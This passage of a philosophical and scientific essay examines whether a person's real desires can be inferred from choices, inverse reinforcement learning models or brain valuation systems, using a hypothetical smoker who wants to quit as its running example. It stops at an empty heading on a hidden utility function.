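# Inferring human desires from the brain and from behaviour, compared with idealized reflection

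## What people want, and two ways of finding out

Philosophers, economists, psychologists and neuroscientists all study what people want, but they do not all mean the same thing by it. Economists mostly care how a person ranks the options in front of her. Neuroscientists look for the brain processes that turn options into choices. Philosophers ask about both, and also whether everything that moves a person to act counts as something she really wants.

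There are two broad ways to find out what a person wants. The empirical way is to infer her desires and beliefs from what she does and how her brain makes decisions. The other is to define her desires as those she would have after reflecting under ideal conditions, with full information, clear reasoning and ample time. The two can give different answers even about ordinary people.

### The smoker

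A hypothetical smoker tells her doctor and her sister, unprompted, that she wants to quit. On her way home from work she passes a shop that sells cigarettes. Over ten working days, she buys a packet on eight and walks past on two. It is unclear from her words and her purchases what she wants.

Someone who had only the till receipts would conclude that she mostly wants cigarettes. But if she strictly ranked the packet against the money in one fixed way, always took what she ranked higher, and met the same situation every evening, she would have bought on all ten days or on none. Anyone who infers a desire from the receipts therefore has to add an assumption about why she bought on only eight. Her ranking may shift, the evenings may differ in ways the receipts leave out, or her ranking may be steady and her choices noisy. In *The Neuroscience of Desire* (2011), a survey written for the online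 forum LessWrong, Luke Muehlhauser reports that many of the neurons involved in choice behave partly at random, so people sometimes take the lesser of two options they value almost equally. The same receipts could then reflect a mild, constant preference for smoking, or a strong wish to quit that prevailed on only two evenings.

Suppose a scanner could record her brain activity at the counter. It might detect a strong response to the packet, and an observer might conclude that she wants it. But a brain may value the same act in more than one way. A process that plans ahead could value the packet quite differently from one that repeats whatever was rewarded before. According to Muehlhauser, the hottest debate in the field in 2011 was whether such systems really send conflicting values into a choice or all feed into one final valuation. He leaned towards the single valuation but thought neither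 view was clearly ahead.

But she says she wants to quit. People are poor at reporting on their own minds, though. *The limits of introspection*, another LessWrong post, quotes the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who concluded that people reporting on their own mental processes do not do so "on the basis of any true introspection" and rely instead on theories they already hold about cause and effect. That should lower our confidence in the smoker's account of *why* she went into the shop. It casts less doubt on her claim that she wants to stop, because she is only reporting a wish, not explaining where it came from.

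Last, suppose she has had a long, quiet weekend to reflect, with every relevant fact in front of her. She would probably want to quit. But she could also decide to carry on, because full information includes a vivid knowledge of what withdrawal feels like and how much she would miss the thing. It is also not obvious why a decision she would make under these imagined conditions should bind her when she is tired and standing on the pavement.

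### Desire, belief, preference, utility

In the minimal sense, a *desire* is a state that disposes a person to bring something about. This is close to the theory that Timothy Schroeder's *Desire* (2009), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes as the most widely held. In its crude version, to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. This implies that a woman with a stutter desires to stutter, because she is disposed to. The usual repair is to say that to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one *believes* are likely to bring it about. In an example from the philosopher Dennis Stampe, a tennis player believes that serving in a certain way will make him double-fault, and the belief itself (through nerves, say) disposes him to serve that way. Even the repaired definition implies that he desires to double-fault, when he does not.

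Other philosophers treat something else as central to desire: pleasure when the desired thing seems to be so, its appearing good, attention that keeps returning to the reasons in its favour, or a role in reward-based learning, the unconscious process by which rewards shape later behaviour. These theories can give different answers about what the smoker wants. She may get little pleasure from the eighth packet and a good deal from the thought of having quit. Quitting also appears good to her, and smoking perhaps does not. But at six in the evening her attention drifts to the cigarettes, and years of reward from smoking have shaped her habits. The minimal sense of desire allows her both desires and leaves open whether a desire has to be anything more than a disposition.

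A *belief* is a state that represents how the world is and, together with desires, explains action. She goes into the shop because she wants cigarettes and believes that the shop sells them. Beliefs also make her purchases harder to interpret. If she believes each evening that this is the last packet before she quits tomorrow, she may want very much to quit and be wrong about what she will do tomorrow. Without that belief, the same eight purchases suggest a weaker desire to quit.

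The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a *preference* as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "A prefers X to Y", which ranks one option above another. Desires are not comparative, so the smoker can want cigarettes and want to quit at the same moment. Logicians usually treat preference as asymmetric by definition, which means she cannot prefer buying cigarettes to not buying them and, at the same moment, prefer the reverse.

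A *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. This is impossible if the preferences run in a circle, as the smoker's might. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man with a pain device in his body and a dial with settings from 0 to 1000. Each week he may turn the dial up one step, which increases his pain negligibly and earns him $10,000, but he may never turn it back. Every step looks worth taking, yet he may end up in such pain that he would gladly give up all the money to return to zero. The smoker's preferences can have the same structure. Tonight's packet does no harm that she could detect, so she always prefers n + 1 packets to n, but she also prefers no packets at all to the N packets of a thirty-year habit. No utility function u can represent both preferences, because the first requires u(n + 1) to be greater than u(n) at every step,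 which makes u(N) greater than u(0), while the second requires u(0) to be greater than u(N).

If one utility function fits a person's choices, others fit too. Arbital's online reference entry *Utility function* gives an example in which the value an agent puts on chocolate ice cream can change slightly without changing the agent's visible preferences. The agent may not represent a utility function at all.

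### Prediction, explanation and authority

People who argue about what the smoker wants are often answering different questions. The shopkeeper needs to know what she *will do*. He can order stock knowing only that she buys four evenings in five, without considering what she thinks or feels.

Her doctor needs to know which state *explains* her behaviour. A nicotine patch may help if she craves nicotine, but will do little if she goes in mainly for the company.

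The smoker's sister has a harder problem. On Sunday the smoker gives her sister her bank card and asks her to keep it all week, whatever the smoker says later. On Monday evening the smoker asks for it back. The sister can predict both requests and may understand what causes each. But she has to decide which desire has *authority*, meaning which should count when she acts on the smoker's behalf. It is not obvious that more facts of the kind the shopkeeper and the doctor use would tell her.

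### How the question got here

Economists once largely agreed that people wanted pleasure and preferred whatever gave them more of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, Irving Fisher in 1892 and Vilfredo Pareto in 1909 attacked this view. Pareto argued that nobody could accurately measure amounts of pleasure, so social scientists should keep to rankings. The notion of utility survived, but where earlier economists had derived preferences from utility, Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, showed how to build a utility function out of preferences.

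Paul Samuelson went further in 1938 and proposed to define preferences by choices, with no reference to mental states. This approach, called revealed preference, was influential, but most economists still treat preferences as something in the mind. Samuelson's own commitment to it is also in doubt. In *Not a behaviorist*, Moscati (2019) examines Samuelson's writing as a doctoral student at Harvard and argues that from about the middle of 1938 he favoured ordinal utility, which ranks options without measuring how much utility each gives.

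Philosophers took up preferences when utilitarians lost confidence in pleasure as the measure of a good life and tried preference satisfaction instead. Few people think that satisfying just any preference makes a person better off, so full-information theories count only what she would want if she knew all the relevant facts. Murphy (1999) records two objections from the 1990s. David Sobel argued that the limitations these theories idealize away help shape what people are able to value. Connie Rosati questioned whether the desires of an idealized self have any authority over the actual one, which is close to the sister's problem with the bank card.

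From the 1950s on, researchers ran experiments in which people's choices broke the axioms of the economists' model, and psychologists later showed that people choose differently when the same options are worded differently. Many economists responded by treating such choices as mistakes and trying to reconstruct what people would have preferred had they reasoned correctly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that economists who do this tacitly assume that a person has two parts, one of which is an inner rational agent. The procedure also goes much of the way towards idealized reflection, because the economist starts from what the smoker bought and tries to work out what she would have bought if she had thought more clearly.

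Behavioural economists had often proposed models that worked like information-processing algorithms, and neuroscientists searched the brain for those algorithms. The new field, called neuroeconomics, grew quickly in the 2000s. By 2011 Muehlhauser could cite more than a dozen studies in humans and other primates which found that two brain regions, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the striatum, encode the value of different goods on a common scale.

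In *Do Humans Want Things?* (2011), Muehlhauser asked how anyone could tell an AI what kind of world people want if people turn out not to have desires in the ordinary sense. One reader objected that words such as "value" and "want" imply something about what a person *should* pursue. Muehlhauser replied that he used them as neuroscientists do, to describe what drives behaviour, and that he planned to apply the facts to normative questions later.

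Muehlhauser made a start early the next year in *The Human's Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)* (2012), where he suggested that one of the brain's valuation systems might hold something like a person's true values. Readers raised sharper versions of the earlier objections. One argued that what the brain computes, whether in any of its parts or as a whole, does not easily convert into considerations about how to decide. Another observed that an idealized description of how people choose differs from an ideal of how they ought to choose, and that the properties of one do not readily carry over to the other. Muehlhauser conceded a good deal, calling his result "extremely weak and preliminary" and saying he was not sure it would turn out to be relevant at all.

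### Supplying data and settling the matter

Both sides of this dispute accept the use of data. A believer in ideal reflection has to know what the smoker now believes about lung cancer, and how her cravings respond to what she learns, before he can say what her reflective self would want. A brain scanner might help him find out. But to resolve the philosophical problem, the empirical programme would have to get from observation to what she really wants without relying on philosophy for the crucial step.

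The data would have to favour one set of beliefs and desires over its rivals, and the eight receipts show how easily two different sets can fit the same record. She would also need to have a settled set of desires for the data to reveal. And the investigators would have to show why the state they had found is what she really wants, rather than only what moved her hand at the counter. If they can do this only by making a *normative assumption*, which is an assumption about what counts as rational or desired that observation does not supply, then they have contributed evidence on the philosophical question but left it open.

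Some philosophers hope to rely more on science by treating desire as a natural kind, something whose nature researchers discover, as chemists discovered what water is. Carolyn Morillo and Schroeder both took this approach, and both traced desire to the brain's dopamine-releasing reward system. Morillo concluded that the system's activity *is* pleasure and that desires are episodes of pleasure, while Schroeder concluded that the activity only causes pleasure and that desires are the mechanisms of reward-based learning. In the entry on desire in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schroeder cites experimental evidence that rats deprived of their reward systems can still experience pleasure in taste, which counts against Morillo's view.

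So brain data can affect a philosophical argument, and Hartner (2014) remarks in *From desire to subjective value* that philosophers now regularly appeal to such data to settle old disputes. But no experiment required Morillo and Schroeder to treat desire as a natural kind. A philosopher who thinks that desire is by its nature about acting or feeling can accept every finding about dopamine and reply that Schroeder has discovered something about learning rather than desire. Schroeder concedes that his theory is likely to seem outlandish at first sight, since it allows desires in a creature that by its nature can neither move nor feel. Even if he is right about what a desire is, the smoker whose sister has the bank card may still have two desires.

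The answer is also hard to check. Suppose a technician reads the smoker's brain and concludes that she really wants to go on smoking, whatever she tells people. He has already treated her words as unreliable. If he also distrusts her purchases, because habit distorts them, he can't use either to confirm his reading, and a second scan would only repeat the first. He could predict what she will buy next week, but that would only answer the shopkeeper's question. One possible solution is to calibrate the method on easy cases, where all the signs agree, and then trust it on hard ones, as scientists often do with instruments. Whether this would work here depends on whether the smoker's desires are just harder to read or whether there is no single answer to what she wants.

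People who disagree about what she wants mostly hold one of four positions, and the first three are versions of the empirical approach. The first is that she wants whatever her choices, taken together, rank highest. The second is that her desires are the values that her brain's decision mechanisms give to her options. The third is that she has whichever beliefs and desires best explain everything she does and says, under a rule of *charity* that prefers explanations on which she is largely reasonable. The fourth, idealized reflection, is that she really wants what she would want after thinking the matter through with full information and ample time, even if she never does.

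## Reading desires from choices

People can lie about what they want, and they are often wrong about why they act, but the smoker's receipts do not depend on her honesty or self-knowledge. Anyone can check them, and each purchase cost her money, unlike answering a questionnaire. An observer can also count her other choices, such as handing her sister the bank card on Sunday and telling her doctor that she wants to quit. With all of these included, the proposal that she wants whatever her choices rank highest seems much less crude than "she buys cigarettes, so she wants them".

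### Consistency

Economists turned to choices partly because they had given up on measuring feelings. In 1871, William Jevons doubted that anyone would ever measure feelings directly, and thought that economists would have to estimate them from their effects. As Camerer, Loewenstein and Prelec recount in *Neuroeconomics* (2005), economists wanted to use feelings to predict behaviour but could assess them only from behaviour, which made them useless for prediction. Samuelson's theory of revealed preference left feelings out and equated what a person prefers with what she chooses.

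Samuelson used a consistency condition to keep this reasoning from being circular. Without one, we could say that the smoker prefers cigarettes because she buys them and buys them because she prefers them, and no purchase could ever prove the theory wrong. Under the condition, if she buys basket A when she could have afforded a different basket B, she must never buy B when she could have afforded A. A person can break this rule, so evidence can refute the theory.

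The condition compares only two baskets at a time, so someone could obey it and still choose in a circle, with A over B, B over C and C over A. Hendrik Houthakker ruled this out in 1950 by extending the condition to whole chains of choices. In 1967 Sydney Afriat worked out when some utility function fits every purchase in a finite list, given the prices at the time.

A purchase reveals a preference for basket A over basket B if a shopper bought A when B would have cost no more. By Afriat's theorem, in the form Hal Varian gave it in 1982, some utility function that gives higher numbers to larger baskets fits her purchases if and only if, whenever a chain of revealed preferences leads from A to Z, she never bought Z when A would have cost strictly less. Without the requirement about larger baskets, a function that gave every basket the same number would fit any purchases.

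To see how the test works, suppose that in week 1 a packet of cigarettes costs $10 and a café lunch $5, and the smoker buys four packets and two lunches for $50. In week 2 the prices swap, and she buys two packets and four lunches, again for $50. In each week she could have bought the other week's basket for $40. She has therefore revealed a preference for each basket over the other, and no utility function of the required kind fits her choices.

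Afriat's version of the test uses inequalities. The economist looks for a utility number U for each week's basket, and a positive number λ for what an extra dollar was worth to her that week, such that for every pair of weeks i and j:

U(i) ≤ U(j) + λ(j) × (cost of basket i at week j's prices − amount spent in week j)

Her purchases require U(2) ≤ U(1) − 10λ(1) and U(1) ≤ U(2) − 10λ(2). Adding these inequalities gives 0 ≤ −10(λ(1) + λ(2)), which is impossible when both λs are positive.

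Now suppose she had bought more of whatever was cheap, with two packets and six lunches in week 1 and six packets and two lunches in week 2. Each basket would have cost $70 in the other week, $20 more than she spent. The inequalities become U(2) ≤ U(1) + 20λ(1) and U(1) ≤ U(2) + 20λ(2), which are easy to satisfy. If both λs are 1, the two baskets can have equal utility, or either can have up to 20 more than the other. So she passes the test, but we can't tell from her purchases which basket she likes better. Data from more weeks with more varied prices would narrow the possibilities.

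Using only prices and purchases, the economist can check whether a consumer buys as if she had a stable ranking of her options, construct a ranking that fits, and use it to predict what a tobacco tax would do, without taking a view on cravings. But a utility function that fits her purchases need not correspond to anything in her head.

### What she thinks she is choosing

Critics of revealed preference often object that it relies on the mental states it was supposed to do without. Suppose the shop has been filling its branded packets with herbal cigarettes, and the smoker has not noticed. She has bought herbal cigarettes eight times, but nobody would say she has revealed a preference for them. To describe her choice properly, the economist needs to know what she believed she was buying.

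Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts part of this. She argues that the objection commits economists to a limited mentalism about *options*, because they must describe the options partly in terms of the agent's mental states. Preferences themselves can still be patterns in behaviour. This seems right as a defence of economists' practice, since they can usually assume that shoppers know what is in the packet. It is less helpful to an observer who hopes to discover the smoker's desires from behaviour alone, because he also needs to know her beliefs. If he infers those from her behaviour too, he has to work out both her beliefs and her desires from the same record.

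Critics also object that a pattern of choices cannot explain the choices that make it up, and that a good theory should identify causes. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that both complaints rest on a view of explanation that the revealed preference theorist should reject. She recommends the unificationist view, on which a theory explains by bringing many separate facts under a few general patterns. A single ranking that covers the smoker's purchases in forty different weeks would explain them in that sense, though her doctor would still want to know what caused them.

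### Adding noise

The ten evenings are a harder case for Samuelson's condition than the two weeks of shopping. No fixed strict ranking fits eight purchases and two refusals unless something else differed between the evenings.

Computer scientists deal with this by building the inconsistency into the model. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, an observer infers what a person wants from her behaviour. He lists the states she can be in, such as outside the shop with money or at home with a packet, the actions open to her in each state, and how likely each action is to lead to each new state. He then infers a *reward function*, R(s, a), which represents what she wants by giving a number to taking action a in state s. The *value* of an action, Q(s, a), is its immediate reward plus the reward she can expect afterwards.

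Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and works towards a *policy*, a full description of what to do in every situation. The inverse problem starts from behaviour and works back, which requires a rule that connects values to actions. The usual rule is that the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, a))

The number β measures how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows, the probability that she takes the option with the highest value approaches 1.

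For the smoker there are two actions, so the ratio of their probabilities is all the observer needs:

P(buy) / P(walk past) = exp(β × [Q(buy) − Q(walk past)]) = 0.8 / 0.2 = 4

If we take logarithms, β times the difference in value is ln 4, or about 1.39. This is positive, so by this rule she prefers to smoke. The receipts determine only this product, so she could value smoking 1.39 units more with β = 1, or 0.139 units more with β = 10.

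The observer can also start with a probability for each possible reward function and update it by Bayes' rule as the receipts come in. If one hypothesis gives smoking a reward ln 4 higher than quitting, and another gives quitting the same advantage over smoking (β = 1 in both), each purchase favours the first by 4 to 1 and each evening she walks past favours the second by 4 to 1. Eight purchases and two refusals therefore favour the smoking hypothesis by 4⁶, or 4,096 to 1. An observer who started with odds of 1,000 to 1 that she wanted to quit would end up thinking she probably wants to smoke.

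The observer can be this confident after ten evenings only by assuming that her mistakes are random. If she has a steady weakness for the shop at six o'clock, her mistakes all point the same way, and watching her for another ten years would make the observer more confident in the wrong answer.

### False beliefs and temptation

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) set out to fix this in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. One of their examples is a person who smokes every day but wishes to quit. They point out that a model could predict her behaviour well and still fail to identify what she values. They kept the noisy-choice rule but added two systematic sources of error.

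One is false belief. The simulated person, or agent, assigns a probability to each way the world might be, updates these probabilities on what she sees, and chooses by her beliefs, which may be false. The other is *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward at delay d counts for only 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k sets how impatient the agent is. With k = 1 and delays in days, she prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 to her today. But $110 in 31 days is worth about $3.44 to her today and $100 in 30 days about $3.23, so she would rather wait for the larger sum. When day 30 arrives, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

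Her choices also depend on whether she expects to change her mind. A *Naive* agent plans as if her future self will weigh things as she does today, while a *Sophisticated* agent predicts the change and plans around it.

In an invented example, a packet gives the smoker 6 units of pleasure at once and 8 units of harm one step later, walking past is worth 0, and k = 1. At the counter the packet is worth 6 − 8/2 = 2, so she leans towards buying, and if β is about 0.69 she buys 80% of the time. Three steps earlier it is worth 6/4 − 8/5 = −0.1, so she leans slightly against. Without discounting it is worth −2. The same eight receipts that counted 4,096 to 1 for smoking are therefore also consistent with each packet being a net loss to her.

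Evans and colleagues choose between such explanations by jointly inferring an agent's beliefs, utilities, discount rate, noise level and type (Naive, Sophisticated or free of discounting). Each hypothesis describes an agent by specifying all five. They give every value within set limits an equal starting probability, then favour the agents most likely to have produced the observed actions.

The test cases are set on a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. In one, Alice takes the shortest route to the café but goes into a donut store on the way. This is odd whichever she prefers, because the other branch was closer to where she started. If she knows the streets, the model leaves two main explanations: her choices are very noisy, or she is Naive. If she is Naive, she must value the café more than the donuts, since she set out for it,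 but not by enough to resist the donuts when she passed them.

Beth reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the tempting donut store. She may be Sophisticated. But if the noodle shop on her route is closed, she may have been heading there, not knowing it was closed, and settled for the café. Her beliefs and her tastes are both unknown, and they are linked, because her route suggests that she likes noodles only if she firmly believed the noodle shop was open. Otherwise, the route is no evidence either way.

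In a third case the agent eats donuts on two occasions and goes to the café once. Evans and colleagues' model still gives a probability of 0.59 (give or take 0.05) that she prefers the café, because she took Beth's long way round to avoid temptation, and the two donuts do not cancel that evidence. In a model without time inconsistency, the donuts count as her preference and the café trip as noise. Her detour is the same kind of evidence as the smoker's bank card. It is her most informative choice, but an observer who sees only the till receipts would miss it.

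Evans and colleagues then asked people to interpret the same behaviour. In one experiment, 120 people who had already seen the agent choose the café twice rated possible explanations of Alice's or Beth's route. They rated highest the explanations that Alice gave in to temptation and that Beth avoided it. In another, 31 people explained Alice's route and 40 explained Beth's in their own words, without being told what the agent knew or had done before. The model's three leading explanations were the same as people's, and false beliefs and plain preferences ranked above time inconsistency in both. In the last experiment, 50 people saw the two donut visits and the one café trip, and 54% inferred that the agent preferred the café.

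The margin on that 54% is 7 points either way, so it is compatible with an even split. It still counts against the rule that people want most what they choose most often, which predicts that nearly everyone would say donuts. A bigger limitation is that the experiments measure agreement with human judges. Alice and Beth are fictional, so they have no actual desires against which to check the judges or the model. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard as a priority.

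Their café result also depends on their modelling choices. The 0.59 rises if they assume in advance that very noisy agents are less likely. They also treat the undiscounted utilities as the agent's preferences and the discounting as a bias. Someone else could say that the smoker cares more about tonight than about next year and is making no mistake. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues that preferring the simplest explanation does not settle the question either.

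### Plans that fail

People also fall short of their goals because planning is hard. Suppose a smoker throws away her cigarettes on Sunday, forgets that she has a party on Monday, and borrows a cigarette there. She has planned badly, but this doesn't show that she never wanted to quit.

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models this kind of failure. The agent plans ahead only up to a randomly drawn limit, carries out the partial plan and then plans again. The observer's program simulates many such planners with different goals and, after each move, gives more weight to the simulations that match it.

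In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) used a maze with three coloured gems, locked doors and single-use keys as their main test. An agent might use a key on a door that brings it closer to its gem, then get stuck at the next door. Older noisy-choice models handle such mistakes badly because they assume that the agent has worked out the whole route in advance. In one example, the agent wastes a key and can no longer reach the red gem. Human observers recognised the red gem as the goal as soon as the door opened, even though they knew the agent would never get it. The noisy-choice model shifted its estimate towards the yellow gem, the only one still reachable without keys.

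In a pilot with eight people and ten routes, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues found that their model's guesses correlated with human guesses at r = 0.89, against 0.51 for the noisy-choice model. Alanqary and colleagues also modelled slips in action and temporary confusion about the goal, such as stacking lettered blocks to spell "paer" instead of "pear". In the maze, where they modelled only bad plans and slips, their model's guesses correlated with 18 people's judgements at 0.87. But the noisy-choice model did slightly better when the agent had only taken a few false steps.

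Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested their method on routes produced by five human players. Three quarters of the way through, its top guess was right 79% of the time in the maze and 73% in a game of spelling words with blocks. This is better evidence than agreement with onlookers, because the guesses could be checked against the players' actual goals. But the method had only three gems or five words to choose from, and people's goals outside the experiment are not limited to a short list. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that they treated every goal as final, although people want many things only as steps to something else. The smoker, for example, might want the cigarette, the break from work, or ten minutes with the people outside.

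### "Mindless economics"

None of these methods measures what happens in the brain. Camerer and colleagues argued in 2005 that economists should start measuring it. They wrote that the "as if" approach made sense while the brain was a black box, but that neuroscience was beginning to allow direct measurement of thoughts and feelings. They also complained that economic models describe people who have already deliberated until further thought would change nothing, while much real behaviour comes from automatic and emotional processes.

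The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer replied in their essay "The Case for Mindless Economics". They allowed that brain research might help economists, as Noahpinion (2015) notes, but they objected to using it as direct evidence against economic models. Those models make no assumptions about the brain and draw no conclusions about it, so findings about the brain cannot refute them. A post on Econlib (2006) finds part of this argument sensible, and compares that part to dismissing a claim that a study of cats has disproved a theorem about prime numbers.

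*The idea of neuroeconomics*, a set of slides from a talk on the same argument, uses risk aversion as its example. Camerer and colleagues had traced much risk-averse behaviour to fear, and fear to the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain. To an economist, a person is risk averse if her utility function for money is concave, meaning that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. The two accounts use "risk averse" for different things, so neither can contradict the other. In the same way, if "she prefers to smoke" only summarizes the smoker's choices, a brain scan showing dread at the counter does not make it false.

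Camerer, in *The case for mindful economics*, answers that part of this is only a definition of economics, which nobody can dispute. He agrees that economists can redescribe much of what happens in the brain in terms of preferences, beliefs and constraints, but thinks this eventually becomes clumsy. He adds that past choices are a poor guide to products nobody has bought yet. Brain evidence could also help rule out some rival theories. Economists have about a dozen explanations for why people avoid bets with unknown odds, and all of them fit the basic pattern of choices.

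Gul and Pesendorfer had also charged that Camerer and colleagues had no example of anyone using brain imaging to measure a choice parameter, such as a person's attitude to risk. Camerer responds with a study in which he and his collaborators estimated, from people's bets, a parameter for how strongly each person disliked unknown odds. It correlated with activity in the right orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes. They extrapolated this relationship to zero activity and predicted that patients with damage there would choose as if the parameter were 0.85. The estimate from the patients' own bets was 0.82. One close match in one group of patients is limited evidence, but it is a real prediction about choice from brain data.

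Others have questioned whether economics was ever as mindless as the essay claimed. *How mindless is standard economics really?* argues that a theory of choice alone is incomplete, because it has content that no procedure for observing choices could reveal, and that standard economics already uses other evidence. Bernheim (2008), in *On the Potential of Neuroeconomics*, argues that people often misunderstand and overstate what brain research can offer economics, but that it could still contribute something.

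Even if Gul and Pesendorfer are right about economics, their argument does not support the view that choices reveal what the smoker *really* wants. They treat the economist's utility function as a summary of her choices, so brain scans cannot refute it. Her sister already knows that the smoker handed over the bank card on Sunday and asked for it back on Monday, but she cannot learn from a summary of those choices which one reflects what the smoker really wants.

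## Reading desires from the brain's decision mechanisms

Two rats may press a lever for cheese at the same rate, one to get the cheese and the other out of habit. Counting their presses would suggest that they want the cheese equally. To tell them apart, an experimenter takes each rat to another cage, lets it eat cheese, makes it ill, and then returns it to the lever. Pressing now delivers nothing, so neither rat can learn anything new from it. Rats with moderate training tend to press less after the illness, because they had been pressing to get the food. Rats with a great deal of training tend to press as before, because they had been pressing out of habit.

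A summary of the smoker's choices cannot show which of them reflects what she wants, but the brain states that produced them might, which is a good reason to look for desires in the brain. Those states are real causes and can differ even where behaviour is the same. Someone who knew them could predict what she would do in situations she has never faced. If scientists found one kind of state behind the actions, feelings and thoughts that people attribute to desire, it would be hard to say what else a desire could be. The case is stronger if the state also has a simple mathematical description, and neuroscientists think they have found part of such a description.

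### Prediction error

The description comes from reinforcement learning, which separates reward from value. In *The Evaluative Mind*, Haas (2023) gives the example of making coffee. Grinding the beans isn't rewarding, but it has value because it leads to drinking the coffee, which is. A state's value, like an action's, includes all the reward still to come.

Learners can improve their estimates of value before the final outcome arrives. In an example that Haas takes from the computer scientist Richard Sutton, a forecaster says on Monday that there is a 90% chance of rain on Saturday, and on Tuesday she lowers this to 60%. She can already conclude that she should be less confident on Mondays like that one. This method is called temporal-difference learning, and it works by computing a *reward prediction error*:

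δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the value the learner gave to the state she was in, r is the reward she received on leaving it, and V(s′) is the value of the state she has reached. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If δ is positive, things have gone better than she expected, and she raises V(s) by a fraction of δ. If δ is negative, she lowers it.

When the smoker had only just started, she saw the shop's sign each evening, then had a packet in her hand, then smoked. Suppose smoking gives a reward of 10, γ is 0.9, all the values start at 0, and she corrects each value by half the error.

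| Evening | Error on getting the packet | Error on smoking | New value of the sign | New value of the packet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 5 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| After many | 0 | 0 | 9 | 10 |

On the first evening only the cigarette is a surprise. By the second, getting the packet is also better than she expected, because the packet has acquired a value. After many evenings neither event surprises her. But if she comes across the same sign in another town, where she was expecting nothing, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 9 − 0 = 8.1. If she opens a packet and finds it empty, the error is 0 + 0 − 10 = −10.

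According to Haas, researchers in the mid-1990s showed that this kind of learning rule closely approximates the firing of neurons that release dopamine. *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals* (Schultz, 2015) describes these neurons as sending a global signal to the striatum and frontal cortex. In recordings from monkeys, the neurons first responded to a juice reward and, after training, to the light that signalled it.

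The prediction error is a poor candidate for a desire, because it is zero on an ordinary evening for a habitual smoker who may want a cigarette very much. The values she has learned from such errors are more promising, and so is the reward used to calculate them.

### Three valuation systems

The brain seems to have more than one set of values. The neuroscientist Peter Dayan describes three systems that value actions or situations in different ways, and Muehlhauser based his 2012 proposal on Dayan's account.

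The *model-based* system plans by searching forward through possible actions, using a map of what leads to what, and working out how good the results would be. The *model-free* system stores, or caches, an estimate of how well things have turned out in the past, which it learns from prediction errors. *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* (Dayan and Berridge, 2014) calls cached values "free-floating" because they can become detached from any specific outcome. The *Pavlovian* system triggers approach to things like food and withdrawal from things like pain, and the same responses to cues that predict them, whether or not the responses help. *Values and actions in aversion* (Dayan and Seymour) describes these responses as powerful but inflexible, and specified in advance by evolution.

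Dayan uses the example of an animal that has learned to press a lever for cheese to show how the systems can disagree. Suppose the cached value of pressing is 8, and then someone poisons the cheese and the animal finds out. The model-based system predicts that pressing the lever will lead to the cheese and then to illness. If illness has a value of −20, the system gives pressing the lever that value too. The cached value is still 8, because it is just a number, with no information about cheese. Bad experiences after pressing would lower it slowly. If each one corrected the value by a tenth of the error, the animal would have to eat the poisoned cheese four times before the value fell below zero.

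The Pavlovian system draws the animal towards the cheese if it still smells like food, without weighing up whether to press the lever. In an experiment Hershberger published in 1986, food moved away from chicks when they approached it and would have come closer if they had retreated, but the chicks could not learn to run away from it.

A brain with enough time and energy might do all its valuing by planning, but planning takes a lot of both. With three options at each of ten steps, there are already 59,049 possible sequences. Cached values take longer to learn but are available at once. According to *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and striatal systems for behavioural control*, the two kinds of control suit different situations. Dayan and Berridge suggest that when the two systems disagree, the brain might rely on the one whose estimates are less uncertain. Planning would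 then tend to win early in training and cached values later, which fits the behaviour of the two rats.

The smoker has the same problem as the animal with the poisoned cheese if her doctor gives her a drug on Monday that will make cigarettes taste foul, and she believes it will work. On her way home, her planning system gives the packet a low value, but the cached value of turning into the shop is the same as it was on Friday, and the smell of smoke from the people outside still attracts her. She could buy a packet she expects not to enjoy and be unable to say why.

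But the division into three may be too neat. Dayan and Berridge discuss an experiment in which rats learned that when a metal lever appeared, they were about to get a squirt of water in the mouth three times as salty as seawater. The rats turned away from the lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall. The researchers then injected drugs that mimic the brain signals of salt deprivation, a state these rats had never been in. The next time the lever appeared, the rats went up to it and nibbled it, although the salt had always tasted nasty to them. A cached value would still have been negative. Dayan and Berridge conclude that Pavlovian responses can involve a model-based evaluation of their own, so planning systems are not the only ones that can take account of a new situation.

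O'Doherty, Cockburn and Pauli, in *Learning, Reward, and Decision Making*, find evidence that model-based and model-free control depend on at least partly distinct sets of neurons. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, think the two are probably ends of a spectrum. A LessWrong post, *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*, suggests that researchers use the distinction because it is salient in AI, whether or not it is relevant to the brain. Some modellers have revived an older view that repetition strengthens a habit directly, without the brain storing any value for it. If they are right, some of the smoker's purchases may not express any valuation.

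### A hidden utility function

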